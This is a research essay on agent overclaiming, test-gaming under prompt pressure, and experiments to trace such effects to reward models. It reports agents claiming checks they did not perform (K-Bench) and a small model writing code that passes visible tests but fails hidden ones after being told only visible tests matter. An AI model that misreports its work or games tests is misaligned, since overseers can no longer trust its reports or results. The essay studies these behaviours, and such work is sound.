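Agents use tools and work over many steps, and a log of their actions lets researchers count checks instead of inferring them from the prose. For *K-Bench*, Brueckner, Patel and colleagues (2026) took the opening messages of 178 sessions from a scientific AI service run by their employer, K-Dense. They ran each request with nine models, and three language models judged the results after opening the files the agents had produced.

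Claude Opus 5 averaged 23.9 verification actions per run, while Gemma 4 31B averaged 0.58. Models that verified more also tended to score higher. That may be because checking improved their work, because stronger models both check more and do better work, or because the judges were impressed by the checks visible in the record.

The judges recorded overclaiming, the most common fault, in 31.4% of their assessments. On the same requests, the rate was below 10% for two of the models and above 44% for two others. The judges often disagreed about individual runs. At least one of the three recorded overclaiming in 54.4% of runs, but all three did in only 12.9%.

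Models that checked their work more often did not always report it more honestly. Claude Opus 5 scored 8.00 out of 10 for honesty, below GPT-5.6 Sol at 9.10 and the weaker GPT-5.6 Luna at 8.78. However, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5 were both judges as well as contestants, and GPT-5.6 Sol gave Claude Opus 5 overall scores 1.8 points lower than the other judges did. The comparison between these models could therefore change with a neutral panel.

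The paper also argues that every model is better at presenting its work than at doing it, since scores averaged 7.33 for communication and 6.22 for scientific accuracy. But the two scales may not be comparable, because a judge could find it easier to give a 7 for clear writing than for sound science. The counts of overclaiming are more useful here, because a judge had to compare what an agent claimed with what it had done in order to record an overclaim.

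More activity isn't always a sign of more care either. Across all runs, those with more tool calls and more reasoning text tended to score higher. But for seven of the nine models, runs with more turns tended to score lower than the same model's other runs, probably because long runs often mean the agent is stuck. If a threat made an agent take twice as many steps, we couldn't tell from the step count whether the agent was checking its work or stuck.

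K-Bench tested finished models and didn't add tips or threats to the requests, so its results establish only that what models claim to have done often differs from what they did. The overclaiming could come from preference training that rewarded confident reports, from automatic checks that ignored the report, or from imitation of human writing.

### Telling a small model that only the visible tests matter

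*Under Pressure* (Usman, 2026) did vary the pressure in the prompt. It gave Qwen 3.5 0.8B, a very small model, four coding tasks with impossible constraints, such as adding up a list of any length in constant time without a loop. After a first attempt, the model received feedback in one of eight tones and tried again. It was shown some of the tests, while others were hidden. Each tone had 20 runs, and the table shows four of the tones.

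| Message after the first attempt | Words admitting the problem | Words suggesting a shortcut | Passed all visible tests | Passed visible but failed a hidden test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm: give the most truthful general answer | 7 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Pressure: only visible tests matter, a shortcut is acceptable | 0 | 11 | 8 | 3 |
| Approval: the team and senior leaders are watching | 0 | 0 | 10 | 1 |
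| Threat: the project will be cut if the benchmark fails | 2 | 2 | 9 | 0 |

In the headline result, the pressure message led to shortcuts in 11 of 20 runs. But that message gave the model permission to take a shortcut, so it changed the task. The scoring was also circular. A program searched each reply for phrases including "visible tests" and "narrow shortcut", which both appear in the pressure message, so a model that repeated the message would count as having taken a shortcut. The calm message created the opposite bias because it contained "cannot" and "general case", two of the phrases that counted as admitting the problem.

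Test results are a better guide, because repeating the prompt can't change them. Three programs written under pressure passed every visible test and failed a hidden one, compared with none in the calm condition. A difference that large would occur by chance about a quarter of the time.

The message about leaders watching is closer to an ordinary incentive prompt, since it doesn't suggest a shortcut. With it, the model passed all the visible tests in 10 runs and all the hidden ones in 9, compared with 1 run each in the calm condition. No program can satisfy the stated constraint in general, so the ones that passed must have either broken it or worked only for some inputs. Yet none of the 20 replies contained any of the words that counted as admitting the problem. The model may have produced more working code and fewer warnings about its limits, which would be the opposite of a general move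 towards caution.

The baseline in that comparison is still a calm message that practically told the model to admit the impossibility, so the comparison overstates the effect of the audience of leaders. Usman also switched off reasoning and limited replies to 220 tokens, which left little room for checks or caveats. In a separate run with a 2-billion-parameter model, admissions fell from 15 of 20 in the calm condition to 2 of 20 under pressure, but that run had the same flaws in its wording and scoring. He measured activations in the finished models but didn't compare them with earlier versions or score the replies with a reward model. The shift could come from ordinary instruction-following, since a model told that only the visible tests matter can follow that instruction without mentioning the general case.

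## How to test whether reward models are the source

If a tip or threat makes a model's answers look more careful, the reward model is one possible cause, but there are at least three other explanations:

- Urgent requests and careful replies often occur together in human writing, so the model learned the pattern in pretraining.
- The example answers in the fine-tuning data were more elaborate when the request sounded serious, and the model learned to do the same.
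- The model treats a mention of stakes as a request for more detail, which is often a reasonable reading.

The last explanation is about how the model interprets the incentive sentence. The model could have learned that interpretation from human writing, example answers or rewards, so the explanation doesn't identify the source. If users intend the sentence that way, a reward model that favours more detail when a prompt mentions stakes matches what they want.

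*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) reports a pressure effect with this kind of explanation. Seven models chose between smaller immediate rewards and larger delayed ones, and the researchers calculated how steeply each model discounted the delayed reward. A sentence about pressure raised this discount rate 2.8-fold in a fresh conversation and 12.6-fold as a follow-up to an earlier answer. The paper's explanation is that models read a repeated question as a request to answer differently. Because the models had been patient at first, a different answer was usually less patient. A test of stakes should therefore start a new conversation for each prompt.

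Three tests would help separate these explanations. Test 1 measures whether the reward model's preference for visible diligence changes with the stakes in the prompt. Test 2 checks at which training stage the incentive effect appears. Test 3 retrains the model with a reward that no longer depends on stakes.

| Explanation | Test 1: stakes interaction | Test 2: where the effect appears | Test 3: effect after retraining |
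|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model credits diligence more under stakes | Positive | Preference training | Smaller |
| Human writing in pretraining | Zero, unless the reward model inherited it | Base model | Much the same |
| Fine-tuning examples | Zero, unless the reward model inherited it | Fine-tuning | Much the same |
| Stakes read as a request for detail | Positive if raters read it that way too | When the model learns to follow requests | Smaller only if rewards taught the reading |

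A positive stakes interaction is therefore not enough to show that raters caused the effect. The underlying language model may have linked urgency with careful replies before developers trained it on preference data to make the reward model.

### Test 1: score the same answers with and without stakes

The first test needs no training. A researcher writes a plain and an elaborate answer to a question x, then has the reward model score both answers to x and to x+s, the same question with a sentence about stakes. The stakes interaction is

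[r(x+s, elaborate) − r(x+s, plain)] − [r(x, elaborate) − r(x, plain)]

Suppose that without the stakes sentence, the elaborate answer scores 1.6 and the plain one 1.0, and that with it, they score 1.5 and 0.4. The elaborate answer's lead grows from 0.6 to 1.1, so the stakes interaction is 0.5. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the predicted share of raters who choose the elaborate answer rises from 65% to 75%. Both scores fall, so a researcher who looked only at the elaborate answer would wrongly conclude that stakes weaken the preference for it.

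The sentence may also shift all scores for its prompt by the same amount, c(x+s). That shift cancels, because each bracket subtracts two scores for the same prompt:

[r(x+s, elaborate) + c(x+s)] − [r(x+s, plain) + c(x+s)] = r(x+s, elaborate) − r(x+s, plain)

By the same argument, any shift c(x) drops out of the second bracket. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski point out in *Poolwise* (2026) that ordinary training leaves such shifts unconstrained, and they can be large in practice. On one set of prompts, differences between prompts accounted for 34% to 64% of the variation in six reward models' scores, although human ratings showed almost no variation between prompts.

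Shifts still matter when a developer uses a reward model to choose training examples from many prompts. If mentioning stakes raised every score, answers to urgent prompts would be overrepresented in the selection. But when Modrzejewski and Radzikowski removed shifts by subtracting an estimate of each prompt's average score, the rated helpfulness of the selected answers fell for all six reward models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The shift from the stakes sentence is worth reporting separately from the interaction.

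Doubling all of a reward model's scores doubles the stakes interaction. Lamparth and colleagues point out that doubling the scores also has the same effect on the best policy as halving β, the strength of the penalty for departing from the reference model. To compare reward models whose scores differ in scale, a researcher could divide each model's interaction by the typical spread of its scores among answers to one prompt.

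A stakes sentence could also widen every score gap, including the gap between right and wrong answers. The elaborate answer's score advantage would then grow even if the reward model had no specific link between stakes and diligence. Detecting this requires answers that differ in correctness as well as appearance.

### Why the wrong answers have to be included

If both answers are correct, it may be reasonable for a reward model to favour the elaborate one more strongly when the prompt mentions high stakes, because someone with a lot to lose may want working they can check. The important test is whether mentioning high stakes also raises the scores of elaborate answers that are wrong.

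The invented scores below are for the four answers about the number of days from 14 March to 2 June. The two reward models give the same scores without stakes, and both have a stakes interaction of 0.5 for the right answers.

| Answer | Both models, no stakes | Model A, stakes | Model B, stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, right (80) | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Elaborate, right (80) | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
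| Plain, wrong (79) | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.6 |
| Elaborate, wrong (79) | 0.7 | 0.6 | −0.5 |

For the wrong answers, the interaction is +0.5 in model A and −0.5 in model B. Model A gives a larger bonus for apparent care when the prompt mentions stakes, whether or not the answer is right. Without stakes, it scores the plain correct answer (80) 0.3 points above the elaborate wrong answer (79), but with stakes it scores the elaborate wrong answer 0.2 points higher. Training on those scores would favour an elaborate error over a short correct answer when the user has said the answer matters.

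In model B, the plain answer of 80 's lead over the elaborate answer of 79 grows from 0.3 to 0.9 points. These scores are consistent with a reward for steps that prove correct when checked. An experiment with only right answers could not distinguish these two reward models.

### Controls for the wording

Adding any sentence to a prompt may change the scores, so Test 1 needs a neutral sentence of similar length, such as "I am writing this on a Tuesday." The researcher would calculate the interaction for that sentence too and compare it with the interaction for the stakes sentence. The test also needs several wordings of the stakes sentence, in case the result depends on one phrase.

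Two more prompts would help test whether the reward model treats stakes as a request for detail. One replaces the stakes sentence with "Please show your working," to measure how much an explicit request changes the elaborate answer's lead. The other keeps the stakes sentence but adds "Reply with the number only." If stakes work by implying a request for detail, this explicit instruction should override it. If the elaborate answer's lead still grows when stakes are mentioned, the reward model is rewarding detail the user asked not to get.

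Scoring takes little compute, so a test can include enough questions to detect quite small interactions. If the interaction varied between questions with a standard deviation of 1 point, about 800 questions would give an 80% chance of detecting an average interaction of 0.1 points. Human raters could judge answers to the same questions, but they would need to make far more comparisons, because each comparison records only which answer the rater preferred.

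### How reward models use the prompt

Reward models adjust their preferences about style to the prompt, but not reliably. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) had language models write four answers to each of 1,097 requests, varying features such as formality, conciseness and structure. A language model then wrote a new prompt to suit each answer. For a question about armed robbery, one prompt was for a precise legal definition and another was for an explanation to use in a safety workshop for teenagers.

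A reward model that ignored the prompt would always rank the four answers in the same order. Each answer is correct for one prompt and wrong for the other three, so that reward model would get 50% of pairs right and pick the best of four 25% of the time. The best results among 24 reward models were 70% for pairs and 49% for best of four. The style preferences of the reward models with these scores therefore depend partly on the prompt, which is the general form of the effect Test 1 is designed to detect.

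The prompts in that benchmark describe an audience or purpose in some detail, and the model that wrote them had seen the answers. "My career depends on this" gives much less information about the style a user wants. Test 1 also needs several wordings, because rewording a prompt can change how a reward model ranks the answers. Zhou and Li tried three versions of each prompt with the same meaning, and the reward model with the highest accuracy on pairs ranked the four answers in the same order across all three only 58% of the time. Some of those changes may be swaps between answers with nearly equal scores.

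*EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reward models can use a description of the user. The researchers wrote pairs of answers that differed in the values they expressed or in style, including verbosity and confidence. They then gave two trained reward models and four language-model judges a profile of the user's preferences. In the best case, accuracy rose from 42% without a profile to about 75% with a full one, which included around 200 statements about values. With only the relevant statements, accuracy was above 99%, but a high figure was likely because the researchers had kept only conversations that GPT-4.1 judged perfectly under that condition.

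When one answer matched the user's values and the other matched the user's preferred style, all six models favored the style match, by 33 percentage points on average. A few words about style can therefore strongly affect these models' choices. The low accuracy with full profiles suggests a stakes sentence might matter less in a long prompt, where the model has more text to process.

Without any profile, most of the models favoured the more verbose answer, while Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the concise one. The paper is inconsistent about which models prefer confident wording. Its results section singles out GPT-4.1-mini, but its discussion attributes the preference to five of the six models. Neither finding shows a preference that changes with the stakes, since a preference for verbosity on every prompt would cancel out in Test 1.

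*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) tested a much simpler case, in which reward models scored single words as answers to questions about the best or worst thing ever. Scores depended more on how positive the positive words were when the question was about the best thing, and more on how negative the negative words were when it was about the worst. So changing the framing of a question can change how much a feature of the answer affects its score, as well as which answer scores highest.

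Human raters, too, seem to give more credit for length in some conversations than in others. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compared answers to the same prompt, controlling for the model that wrote them, and found that answers one standard deviation longer were rated 5.56 points higher. This association was 1.68 points stronger in conversations about controversial topics and also stronger for longer prompts. Markers of caution had almost no association with ratings (0.05 points).

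This is the closest human parallel to a stakes interaction among these studies, but controversial topics often need longer answers because there are more views to cover. The topic was part of the question, as in the research on high-stakes professional advice. None of these studies added a sentence about stakes to an otherwise unchanged question, so they make a stakes interaction plausible but don't measure it.

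### Test 2: find the stage at which the effect appears

The second test compares the effects of incentive prompts on three versions of one open model: the base model after pretraining, the version fine-tuned on example answers, and the version trained on preferences. An effect already present in the base model would suggest that pretraining is the source. One that first appears after fine-tuning would suggest the example answers, and one that appears or grows after preference training would suggest the preferences.

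Base models are awkward to test, since one might continue "my career depends on this" with another paragraph in the user's voice. One solution is to measure how likely each version is to give two fixed answers instead of letting it write its own. The incentive effect is then a difference in log odds:

D = log[π(elaborate | x+s) / π(plain | x+s)] − log[π(elaborate | x) / π(plain | x)]

D is zero if the stakes sentence has no effect on the odds of the elaborate answer. The formula for the best policy, given earlier, leads to a simple prediction for preference training:

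D after training = D before training + stakes interaction / β

This lets a researcher use Test 1 to predict the result of Test 2. Suppose the stakes interaction and β are both 0.5, and stakes multiply the odds of the elaborate answer by 1.5 in the fine-tuned model. Training should multiply that factor by e, or about 2.7, which raises it to about 4.1 in the final model. Real training is unlikely to match this exactly, but the effect should at least grow more for questions with a larger stakes interaction.

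D also helps distinguish the three training routes. Route (b), which works through the spread of answers, would leave D unchanged. If D grows even though the stakes interaction is zero, the policy has probably carried over behavior learned on other serious prompts, as in route (c).

Tülu 3, a family of open models built on Meta's Llama 3.1, is a good candidate because its developers released the fine-tuned and preference-trained versions as well as a reward model. The preference-trained version learned directly from preference data, so its reward is implicit in the change from the fine-tuned model, and β times the growth in D is the implicit stakes interaction. The separate reward model could give a different result. When Zhou and Li used both to choose between answers, the separate reward model was right on 63% of pairs and the preference-trained model on 55%.

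An effect doesn't always originate in the training stage where it first appears. Developers often use other chatbots to write fine-tuning examples, and those chatbots may have learned their style from preference data. An effect that appears during fine-tuning could therefore have come from another company's reward model. Recent pretraining text also contains chatbot answers, so even an effect in the base model might not come entirely from human writing. Testing an older base model would reduce that problem.

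### Test 3: retrain with a corrected reward

The third test is to train two copies of the same model, one with the original reward model and one with a corrected version, and compare how incentive prompts affect them. The type of correction matters because the obvious one leaves the stakes interaction intact.

In the earlier example with two right answers, a length penalty that subtracts 0.6 from the elaborate answer's score in both conditions would reduce its lead from 0.6 to 0 without stakes and from 1.1 to 0.5 with them. The stakes interaction would still be 0.5. A uniform length penalty can weaken an incentive effect that comes from more varied answers, but it can't remove one that comes from extra credit under stakes.

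Hiding the stakes sentence from the reward model would be a better correction for that purpose. The policy would answer the full prompt, x+s, while the reward model would score the answer as a reply to x. The stakes interaction would then be exactly zero, and the general preferences about length and structure would stay the same. If the incentive effect shrank compared with ordinary training, the difference would be due to how that sentence had affected the reward model's scores. Hiding the sentence would make a difference only if enough training prompts mentioned stakes.

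Published corrections mostly target the general preferences. In the length-penalty experiment described earlier, Lamparth and colleagues used three penalty strengths, including zero, with four training runs at each. As the penalty rose, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens and accuracy on open-ended trivia fell from 56% to 41%. Stated confidence rose from an average of 0.80 to 0.84 and became a poorer guide to which answers were right. They use the term "bias substitution" for such a shift from one rewarded feature to another.

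They also prove that scores on a fixed set of answers can't rule this out. Their proof constructs four cases in which the corrected reward model has identical results on the test set, but training leads to a clean success in one, a partly spoiled success in another, substitution in a third and overcorrection in the last. Only the reference model differs between the cases. This can happen because training moves the policy towards answers that the test set may not contain. They surveyed 30 published works on correcting reward models, and none reported enough about the trained policy to confirm a clean success.

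*BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tries to correct for several features at once, including length, formatting, confidence and hedging. The method finds directions for these features in the reward model's activations, then edits the final layer's weights so that the score depends less on those directions. It chooses which edits to apply based on the answers and scores in each new dataset.

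| Model trained | Average words before training | With original reward | With edited reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 274 | 331 | 285 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 301 | 318 | 291 |

For Qwen3-4B, the edit removed 46 of the 57 words that ordinary training had added. A language-model judge rated the answers slightly higher than those produced with the original reward (4.53 out of 10, against 4.29). For Llama, quality was about the same. This is good evidence that this reward model caused much of the added length, but its biases were unusually strong. Before the edit, when style and human preference conflicted, it chose the answer people preferred only 20% of the time.

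Unlike a length penalty, an edit of this kind could reduce the stakes interaction. If the reward model represents length more strongly in its activations when the prompt mentions stakes, weakening the length direction would also weaken that extra response. Liu and colleagues didn't vary stakes, but a researcher could repeat Test 1 on the edited reward model before doing any training.

### Why length alone can't settle the matter

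A third correction shows that word counts can be misleading. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) looked for neurons in a reward model whose activity tracked length, paragraph breaks, bold text, exclamation marks or overlap with the prompt. They replaced those neurons' activations with typical values, then used the reward model to choose training pairs for Gemma 2 9B. They also tried a plain length penalty.

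| Training of Gemma 2 9B | Characters per answer | Paragraph breaks | Bold markers | Exclamation marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 1,323 | 7.80 | 14.8 | 0.42 |
| Original reward model | 1,538 | 8.62 | 21.2 | 0.50 |
| Length penalty | 1,194 | 7.64 | 18.3 | 0.66 |
| Neuron correction | 1,511 | 7.85 | 20.1 | 0.49 |

The neuron correction hardly changed the length of the answers but removed nearly all of the added paragraph breaks, so a character count alone would have suggested that it did almost nothing. The length penalty made the answers shorter than they were originally, but exclamation marks became more common. With a second reward model, the same penalty left exclamation marks unchanged, so penalizing one feature doesn't always increase another.

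The same mistake is possible with incentive effects. Suppose a stakes sentence adds 20 words to an answer both before and after preference training, but adds a heading and a caveat only after training. Someone who compared only word counts might rule out the reward model as the source, even though training had created a new response to stakes. Turning a paragraph into a list can also make an answer look much more careful without making it longer, and both reward models and people strongly preferred lists in Bharadwaj and colleagues' rewritten pairs.

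Test 3 therefore requires counting headings, lists, caveats, statements of confidence and claims of checking as well as words, and marking the answers for correctness. Zhou and Ackerman's method is useful for analysing these counts. They treated a feature as a possible explanation of their judges' preferences only if they had good evidence that the stronger prompt had increased it and that the judges tended to give higher scores to answers with more of it. The equivalent in Test 3 would be a feature that stakes increase after training and that the original reward model credits more under stakes.

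Some corrections could even strengthen the stakes interaction. In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) train a reward model to rely more on how well an answer reflects the intent of the prompt. They estimate this by trying to reconstruct a numerical representation of the prompt from the answer. The method assumes that features such as padding are independent of the prompt, so it has no term for padding that earns more credit on some prompts than on others. If the stakes sentence counts as part of the user's intent, a reward model trained this way might respond to it more.

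One pair of training runs would not be enough for Test 3, because results vary even between runs with the same settings. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski retrained small reward models with unchanged settings, the new versions ranked 15% to 19% of answer pairs differently from the originals. A researcher would need several runs with each reward, and the incentive effect would have to differ more between the two rewards than between runs with the same reward.
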